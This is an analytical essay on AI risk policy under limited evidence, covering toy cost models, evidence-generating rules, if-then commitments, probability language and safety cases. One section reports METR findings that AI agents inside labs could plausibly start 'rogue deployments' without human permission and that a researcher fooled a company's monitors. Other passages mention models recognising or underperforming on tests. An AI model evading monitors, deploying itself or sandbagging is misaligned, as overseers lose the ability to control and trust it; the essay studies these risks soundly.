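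These three findings are not independent. Bengio chaired both editions of the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the 2026 edition when it describes the dilemma.

### A question of timing

Bengio gives the example of academic cheating with general-purpose AI, a risk that went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for good statistics would have acted too late to prevent it.

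The importance of timing is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a government is considering a rule that costs C and would prevent a harm of size L. If nobody acts, the harm has probability p. If the government waits and the harm is on its way, a clear warning comes in time with probability q, and the government then pays C and prevents the harm. On average, waiting costs

p(1 − q)L + pqC.

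The first term is the harm that arrives without warning, and the second is the cost of acting on a warning. Acting now simply costs C. If p is 10%, L is 100 and C is 5, the results are:

| Chance of a warning in time (q) | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice | Acting now is cheaper if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 5 | Wait | 34% |
| 0.53 | 5 | 5 | Equal | 10% |
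| 0.4 | 6.2 | 5 | Act now | 8% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Act now | 5% |

The danger is equally likely and equally bad in every row, yet the better choice changes from waiting to acting as q falls. An official who thinks the harm has a 30% chance but trusts that a warning will come (q = 0.9) should wait, while a less worried official who thinks it has a 10% chance but doubts that a warning will come (q = 0.4) should act. A government therefore needs to know how likely a warning is as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

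A warning comes in time only if the government can still respond. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a law takes two years, a warning eighteen months before the harm is too late, however convincing it is.

The chance of a timely warning also depends on who receives it. The UN panel describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found many unknown flaws in widely used software within weeks of testing. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. The evidence came before general release, but the developer saw it first and chose the response. A government that relies on what developers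 decide to share has a lower q than the developers do.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the early rule works. Suppose instead that the government designs it on thin evidence and it prevents only half of the harm. Acting now then leads to an average total loss of 10, with 5 from the rule itself and 5 from the harm it fails to prevent, and waiting at q = 0.4 becomes the better choice again. If the government could replace the rule once a warning came, the total would fall to 8.2. The extra loss of 1.8 comes from entrenchment, the danger that Bengio and colleagues added in 2026.

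This could also happen to the rules they describe that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers questions, which such a threshold does not count.

Waiting can also be hard to undo. Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so a government that postpones a decision about such models has in effect allowed their release. The UN panel warns in general terms that mistakes in governing AI "are not always reversible".

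The model also assumes that the same people bear the cost of prevention and the harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the harms would fall on third parties rather than on the companies that could prevent them. With the numbers above, a company that paid the whole cost of prevention but bore only a tenth of the harm would never gain by acting early, even if it expected no warning.

### When demands for evidence cause delay

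One objection to waiting is that evidence may not accumulate by itself. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating can make it harder to obtain. A strict standard also favours action on risks that are easy to study.

They give several reasons why the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in early 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure. One study they cite found that many tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected how capable the systems were.

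An unprecedented disaster has no earlier cases to serve as evidence. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. They are enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster per flight was below about 28%, by the same calculation that applies when a model fails every attempt at a task.

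Companies may also have reasons not to create evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an opposing lawyer could use engineers' emails about possible defects in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer records of danger to disclose, so a government waiting for those records may never get them.

Casper and colleagues also compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries called for more research to postpone regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history gives good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what they stand to gain. It supports early action on AI less strongly, because researchers had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking kills, whereas much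 of the evidence about AI catastrophes is still theoretical. Casper and colleagues also caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as part of one camp.

### The case against acting early

Casper and colleagues quote several people who opposed early regulation in 2024. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there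 is no past data to check the estimates against.

These statements predate the January 2025 report, but they suggest a serious criticism of it. Calling the choice a dilemma assumes that waiting is dangerous. In the model, waiting has the lower expected loss whenever pL is less than C, even if q is zero. With L at 100 and C at 5, this is the case whenever the harm is less than 5% likely. None of the three official statements gives a probability or a range, so a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has shown there is a dilemma. Casado's point strengthens this reply, because L should include only the harm that AI adds.

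Missing data is a less convincing reason to wait. If nobody can estimate p, nobody can show that pL is less than C either, and a government that waits relies on a guess about p or q as much as one that acts. According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should avoid committing themselves. That advice rules out expensive or permanent measures but allows cheap ones that a government can later drop.

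Some researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise also distinguish between light and demanding measures. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard if governments pursue "highly committal policy". They also supported incident reporting and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues complain that the group's four proposed milestones, such as a list of the ways AI could cause harm, were too vague for anyone to tell whether a government had reached them. But both groups want governments to help produce evidence, and they disagree mainly about how much governments should require in the meantime.

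### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

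A threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to danger, so a government that used one to ban models would ban some harmless ones. If it only required developers to register models above the threshold, its mistakes would create extra paperwork for some companies.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registration, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that China, the EU and the United States had begun to introduce such measures, but too recently to know how useful they would be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends several kinds of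 "evidence-generating policy", because the science of testing AI is immature.

In the model, such a rule raises q, the chance of a timely warning. If reporting requirements cost 1 and raise q from 0.4 to 0.9, the average total cost is 1 + 1.45 = 2.45, which is less than half the cost of acting now and well below the 6.2 of waiting passively. With these numbers, the best choice is to introduce the reporting requirements and then wait, which is neither of the two bad options presented in the official statements.

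Opponents might object that the 15 measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of what the measures require. This reply is weaker for smaller companies, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff to write reports. Opponents might also object that the information produced would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

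Reporting is also limited because a report on one model may contain no sign of a dangerous ability that appears suddenly in the next. Rules that require tests before release would give some warning, but only if the tests detect the ability.

### Deciding in advance what to do

A government can have good evidence and still act too late because its members argue about what the evidence means. To prevent this, a company or government can make "if-then" commitments, such as capability thresholds, which specify in advance what evidence would trigger a measure. People can agree on these commitments even if they disagree about whether the danger will ever appear.

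Suppose that evidence has an 80% chance of appearing before the harm, and that the government then has a 50% chance of acting quickly enough, so q = 0.4. If an agreed trigger raises the government's chance of acting quickly enough to 90%, q becomes 0.72 and the average cost of waiting falls from 6.2 to about 3.2, below the cost of acting now. Triggers also cause false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm were 20% when no harm was coming, the government would sometimes adopt an unnecessary measure, and the average cost of waiting would rise to about 4.1.

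Bengio describes two kinds of early warning system: one in which new evidence of risk triggers specific measures, and one in which developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The second kind puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, so it protects people even when q is low. But it also delays harmless models whose developers cannot prove they are safe.

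Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many contain if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. Most such commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. The commitments also fail if people cannot tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's old test for automated research, for example, stopped being informative once the company's models could do the tasks.

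### What "limited evidence" covers

The dilemma comes mainly from forecast uncertainty, because nobody knows how soon a dangerous ability will appear or how much warning there will be. If a government knew that the evidence would arrive in time, it could usually wait. If it knew that the evidence would arrive too late, it would only have to decide whether the danger justified the downsides of acting now. Bengio's 2025 version expresses this uncertainty by mentioning "sudden leaps" in ability. The UN panel mentions only that evidence lags behind development, which describes a fast pace but not an uncertain one.

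The other kinds of uncertainty affect how useful a warning would be. All three reports discuss some of them, but often at a distance from the statement of the dilemma, where they become "limited evidence", "conclusive data" or simply "the evidence". This matters because waiting helps with some kinds much more than others:

| Kind of uncertainty | Where the three reports connect it with the dilemma | What waiting would bring |
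|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nowhere | Little, since testers can run more trials now |
| Elicitation | 2026 edition and UN panel: models may recognise tests or underperform on them | Possibly worse evidence, if models get better at this |
| Transfer | 2026 edition: the "evaluation gap" | Records of real use, including real harm |
| Threat-model | Nowhere directly | Real attacks, though specialists can study likely routes now |
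| Safeguard | 2026 edition: protections may not hold for more capable systems | Experience with today's protections, but not with future ones |
| Forecast | All three, though the UN panel mentions only pace | The answer, once the date arrives |
| Ignorance | 2026 edition: "unknown unknowns" | Surprises, at no predictable time |

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the most kinds of uncertainty. They trace the evidence dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have but policymakers lack. The second cause is not one of the seven kinds of uncertainty, because developers already have the information. A government can resolve it by requiring disclosure, without new research.

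The UN panel links the dilemma to the difficulty of testing AI. After listing problems such as models that have memorised the answers to public tests, and remedies such as monitoring models after release, it calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Better tests would reduce elicitation and transfer uncertainty, but they would not show whether a government's measures work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and reports elsewhere that the evidence on whether they work "remains thin".

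The panel uses no fixed scale of likelihood or confidence, and its precision varies by subject. It warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not say how likely this is. On economics, it gives a range of forecasts and explains why they differ. It notes that experts disagree much more about what a given amount of AI progress would do to the economy than about how much progress there will be. Its precision on weapons falls between these two. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". This is threat-model uncertainty, but the panel lists it as an evidence gap and does not connect it with the evidence dilemma.

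An official who reads that evidence on biological weapons is "limited" cannot tell whether to wait for more evidence before acting. Waiting may be sensible if the problem is that a trial had only forty participants, since a larger trial could produce results within months. But if nobody knows whether success in a trial carries over to a real attack, waiting is riskier, because the most convincing evidence would come from an attack.

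## Would probabilities or a fixed scale of confidence serve readers better?

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

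METR had plenty of evidence for these verdicts. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. But the summary verdict on ability and motive uses the word "plausibly", which could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

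Developers' phrases have the same problem at lower probabilities. "Very low" could mean 1% or 0.01%. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Suppose a company releases 40 models over ten years, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 33%. At 0.01% per model, it is 0.4%.

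In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would expect most of the world to reject a "whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation, even if taking it brought AI's benefits sooner. Readers who share that view need to know whether a risk described as "very low" is above or below 1%.

The IPCC's scale and the British yardstick would not help readers distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because both risks get the lowest term on each scale. A scale for AI catastrophes would need several terms below 1%, perhaps one for each factor of ten. To choose among them, assessors would have to estimate a probability at least roughly.

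### What numbers add

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for putting numbers on at least some AI risks. Numbers help officials rank risks, weigh them against benefits, and find the step in a scenario where AI adds most to the harm. Analysts can also add numbers together, but they can't tell whether three "very low" risks add up to a "low" one. Outsiders can correct numerical estimates by comparing them with incident records and trial results.

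Touzet and colleagues point out that most published figures measure what a model can do, which is only one input to an estimate of risk. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's simulated network, for example, does not measure how likely somebody is to use the model to shut down a hospital.

The nuclear industry had a similar debate. American regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In the 1960s experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach them, so regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate those probabilities. Critics attacked the figures, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the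 dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island, later in 1979, developed from faults of that kind.

The commission could learn this without accurate totals. To calculate any total, the analysts had to write down every step that could lead to an accident and how often they assumed it would happen, so other people could dispute each one. A developer that writes "very low" may have done the same work, but it can use the phrase without doing so.

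### The case against numbers

Touzet and colleagues accept that AI has little history from which to calculate how often things go wrong, and that nobody can test a model under fully realistic conditions. Analysts therefore have to ask experts, who may disagree as widely as the AI experts and superforecasters in METR's 2025 study did about extreme events. Averaging the two groups' medians would give 9% or more, a figure neither group believed.

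A number can also look more reliable than it is. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones, and that a figure is only as good as the assumptions behind it. They give the example of an AI system that detects phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. An analyst might assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. If that chance is 1%, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. But attackers learn from failure. If their chance of success rises by one percentage point after every ten attempts, the probability is over 99%. Both calculations give a precise answer, and data from the first ten attempts would hardly help an analyst choose between them.

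Numbers can also tempt companies to understate risk. If a regulator forbids models with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, companies have a reason to arrive at an estimate of 0.09%. Nobody could prove them wrong for years, because even a model with a true risk of 1% would probably not cause a catastrophe. But companies have the same incentive to choose reassuring words, and outsiders can challenge a calculation more easily than a verbal description.

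In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can assign probabilities only to events they can describe. More data would not answer this objection. When a regulator assesses a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. Frontier AI, by contrast, may cause some harms that nobody has imagined. If an analyst lists ten routes to catastrophe and estimates their combined probability at 0.1%, that figure leaves out any route not on the list. It is at best a minimum, but readers will probably take it for the total.

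Carpenter and colleagues still see a role for numbers. They propose that one team regularly invent detailed catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of explosive.

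Keeping the two teams separate is important because a detailed story often seems more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. People who did not write the story may resist this effect more easily. The process helps analysts think of some events they had not imagined and debate their probabilities. It cannot show how many events they have still missed, so even a mature version would need to state its total as "from the routes we have considered".

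Publishing more evidence is another response to vague verdicts. METR ran a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence on their internal incidents, on whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and on how much AI is speeding up their research. Specialists could use this evidence to make their own estimates, but most officials would still have to depend on somebody else's summary.

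### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Test scores are the easiest quantities to forecast. For its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters to predict when AI would reach particular scores on its tests. These forecasts have an advantage over risk ratings because later tests can show whether they were right. But they leave out the steps between a high score and a catastrophe, and they lose their value if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing.

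SaferAI, the non-profit where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has tried to estimate the harm itself. Its researchers built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. Every model calculates the expected damage in a year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers began with values for a world where attackers do not use AI. They then asked how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess with upper and lower bounds, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the researchers used language models instead of experts for most of the other estimates. On the ransomware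 scenario, the two methods gave reasonably similar probabilities, but the language models gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

A simple example shows how the uncertainty builds up. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million. Now suppose that analysts are 95% sure that each of the four figures is within a factor of three of the truth. The uncertainty in the total depends on how the errors are related:

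| How the errors in the four figures are related | Range around $10 million |
|---|---|
| Independent, so they partly cancel out | $1.1 million to $90 million |
| All in the same direction | $0.12 million to $810 million |

Errors could easily be in the same direction. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more groups will attack, and each will do so more often. But companies that suffer losses will improve their defences. SaferAI's models assume that the factors are independent and that defences stay the same, so they would leave out both effects.

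Some researchers would rather show experts the AI model and ask directly for the total damage, since experts can allow for such effects in their heads. They also argue that experts can agree on narrow questions about every step but disagree about the total, because they disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the analyst's choice of formula hides this disagreement. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who give only a total may each be imagining a different attack. An analyst could use both methods and investigate when the results conflict.

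SaferAI found that the range of possible damage widened substantially for AI models more capable than those available in late 2025. Its researchers have not yet compared their estimates with real incidents and warn against using them directly for decisions. For now, the estimates are more useful for identifying sources of uncertainty. For example, estimated damage depended much more on one of the two hacking tests than on the other, which suggests to developers which kind of test they should improve.

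### A range with a rating

A developer that cannot defend a single figure may be able to defend a range, if it also reports how much it knows. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which researchers developed for risks in other industries. An evaluator who is unsure how often a model gives false information might put the chance between 25% and 50%. This "interval probability" expresses the evaluator's belief that false information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as heads in one toss.

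This range is supposed to cover doubts that a confidence interval leaves out, so an evaluator who suspects the test is unrealistic can widen it.

The evaluator then considers the data, methods and main assumptions, and rates the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues stress that this rating does not measure the quality of the assessment. Careful analysts with little data should call their knowledge weak, but their work may still be better than an assessment with more data and hidden assumptions. A developer can therefore report weak knowledge about an unprecedented danger without embarrassment.

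IPCC guidance, by contrast, is generally to leave out a likelihood unless confidence is at least high. If AI developers followed that rule, they would hardly ever give a likelihood for a catastrophe, and readers would get the least information about the risks that experts understand least. The rule is reasonable for a panel that can wait several years for its next report. But a company about to release a model has to act on some view of the risk, and a wide range with a "weak" rating would at least show others that view.

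In its May review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR (2026) came close to this format by judging the rating and the evidence for it separately. A number or range in place of "very low" would have completed the format.

Researchers also neglect uncertainty about more ordinary AI risks. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in AI systems for hiring, where real outcomes are plentiful. Only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time researchers reported their results without any estimate of variability. A lack of catastrophes to count therefore cannot be the only reason AI documents express uncertainty poorly. Wilson and colleagues propose a standard "report card" for AI risks to correct this, but have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

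### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim usually sounds certain, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could report its doubt about such a claim.

They compare the problem with weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, which indicates how far to trust the forecaster. Similarly, a developer could claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1% and add that it is 95% confident in the argument for this claim. "Confidence" here is a probability, whereas the guidance for IPCC reports forbids reading the term that way in those reports.

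The second figure can matter more than the first. If the argument is wrong, the risk could be much higher than 0.1%. The overall risk is then

(confidence × claimed risk) + ((1 − confidence) × risk if the argument is wrong).

With a claimed risk of 0.1%, the results are:

| Confidence in the argument | Overall risk if a wrong argument means a 2% risk | Overall risk if a wrong argument means a 10% risk |
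|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 95% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 80% | 0.48% | 2.1% |

If a developer is 95% confident in its safety argument, and the risk is 10% if the argument is wrong, reducing the claimed risk from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the overall risk only from 0.60% to 0.51%. The developer should spend its time checking the argument rather than refining the estimate. A reader who sees only "0.1%" can't tell that most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

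High confidence is hard to justify, however. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the part falls to 70%. A case with 50 components would need 99.9% for each. They doubt that developers could reach such levels, especially when a component depends on predicting what people will do.

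Several independent arguments for the same claim would reduce the problem, but arguments about AI often share an assumption, such as that the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of human experts to estimate the confidence in each component. Other people can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is difficult with a panel of experts, but the results can still be consistently wrong. They found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case even when the numbers were doubtful, much as the nuclear analysts learned more from their assumptions than from their totals. Aircraft and car makers can avoid some of this work by following engineering standards that specify how much checking each level of danger requires, but frontier AI has no such standard.

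Even a well-supported figure is of little use to an executive who does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that companies working under time pressure, and increasingly using AI-written documents, may produce convincing safety cases that nobody has properly understood. They propose that whoever approves a model show that they can explain the case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it. The approver would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. This would provide evidence of the approver's understanding, which neither a probability nor a rating does, but the researchers have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers.

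### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a developer has written, "The risk of catastrophic sabotage by this model is very low but not negligible." With invented figures, an interval probability and a rating would turn this into:

> We judge that there is a 0.02% to 1% chance that sabotage by this model will contribute to at least 1,000 deaths in the next year. Our knowledge is weak, mainly because we do not know how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

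In the style of a safety case, it would become:

> The chance that sabotage by this model will contribute to at least 1,000 deaths in the next year is no more than 1%. We are 90% confident in our argument for this claim. Most of our doubt is about whether the model recognises tests.

To write either version, the developer has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and what period the estimate covers. The original sentence specifies neither. Two reviewers who both accepted "very low" might then discover that one was thinking of a year and the other of the model's whole period of use.

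The range is more useful for deciding what to do. All of it is above one in 10,000, the chance at which the $25 million safeguards in the earlier example became worth having, and its upper end is at the level Barnes thinks the world would reject. The safety-case version is better for holding the developer to a limit, because it makes a definite claim that reviewers can challenge. But "no more than 1%" is easy to misread as a limit on the overall risk. Suppose the risk is 10% if the argument is wrong. The overall risk could then be as high as 1.9%.

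Both versions could still be badly wrong, and a year without a catastrophe would barely test either. But if a company published such statements for every model, outsiders could see whether its estimates rose as its models became more capable. They could not see this when Anthropic used "very low but not negligible" for both Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

### How readers understand the words

A fixed scale of words would help only if readers understood the words as intended. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. Participants tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely", for example, to mean a lower probability. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, readers' estimates were closer to the IPCC's ranges when the numbers appeared next to the words in each sentence.

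Developers could easily copy this practice of putting numbers in the text. A table of definitions at the front of a long report helps less, because many readers never see it or forget it. Numbers in the text would be especially useful for AI catastrophes. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% overestimates the risk by a factor of two if the writer meant 10%, but by a factor of 2,000 if the writer meant 0.01%.

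Phrases that convey the same probability can also lead people to different decisions. In an experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, published in 1999, some people read that there was "some possibility" a migraine treatment would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. Both groups put the chance of success at roughly 30%, but about nine in ten of those who read "some possibility" would have recommended the treatment, compared with only about a third of those who read "quite uncertain". Such phrases direct attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't.

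Experiments by Marie Juanchich and colleagues suggest that negative phrases also influence how people judge the evidence. Readers tended to think the science behind a statement was weaker when it used a term such as "unlikely" than when it used a positive phrase for a similar probability, such as "a small probability". A scientist with excellent evidence that an event has a 10% chance can therefore unintentionally make the finding sound doubtful by calling the event "unlikely".

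The phrases in AI risk documents are probably open to the same misreading. "Very low but not negligible" suggests both that the risk is small and that it matters, and "cannot rule out" is negative in form but draws attention to the danger. Experiments on climate reports aren't enough to predict how readers will interpret these phrases, but developers could easily test their own wording on a few hundred people before publishing it.

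Numbers do not solve every communication problem either. Wilson and colleagues note that people judge a risk partly by how familiar it is and how much control they feel they have over it. They also report some agreement among specialists that readers find a probability more informative and trustworthy when it comes with a rating of the knowledge behind it than when it comes with other expressions of uncertainty. The best-supported format therefore combines a word, a numerical range beside it, and a separate rating with a reason.

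### What the rules require

No major rule on frontier AI requires this combination. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on signatories to model the most serious, or "systemic", risks. Signatories also commit to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" from each. However, the estimate may be qualitative, so a company can meet this commitment with a word such as "moderate", and the code does not define how probable that is.

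The code is more specific about the reasons an estimate might be wrong. Signatories must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In setting it, they must consider that the model may improve after the assessment (forecast uncertainty), that tests may not have drawn out its full ability (elicitation uncertainty), and that people may get around the safeguards (safeguard uncertainty). The code does not specify how large the margin should be or require a rating of confidence. Companies send the full reports to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

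California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe numerically, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It describes likelihood only in words, requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material" without giving a probability for "material". It also doesn't require developers to report how confident they are in their assessments.

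California law also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, although it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition could discourage precise claims, because a prosecutor could compare "below 0.1%" with a company's internal estimates but would struggle to show that "very low" was false. A developer's lawyer might therefore prefer the vaguer phrase, even if the engineers had calculated a range. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting numerical estimates that a company made honestly and explained.

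New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It does not prescribe a scale of likelihood or confidence either.

STREAM, a voluntary standard that a group of researchers published in August 2025, has the most detailed requirements for reporting uncertainty. It covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers should report how many times they ran each test, confidence intervals for the results, and how they tried to draw out the model's full ability. They should also report what results would have changed their conclusion, how much time staff had to interpret the results, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed. The Claude Opus 4 card gave some biology scores without the error bars that STREAM would have required. But the standard applies to individual tests, so a developer could meet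 it in full without stating how probable a catastrophe is.
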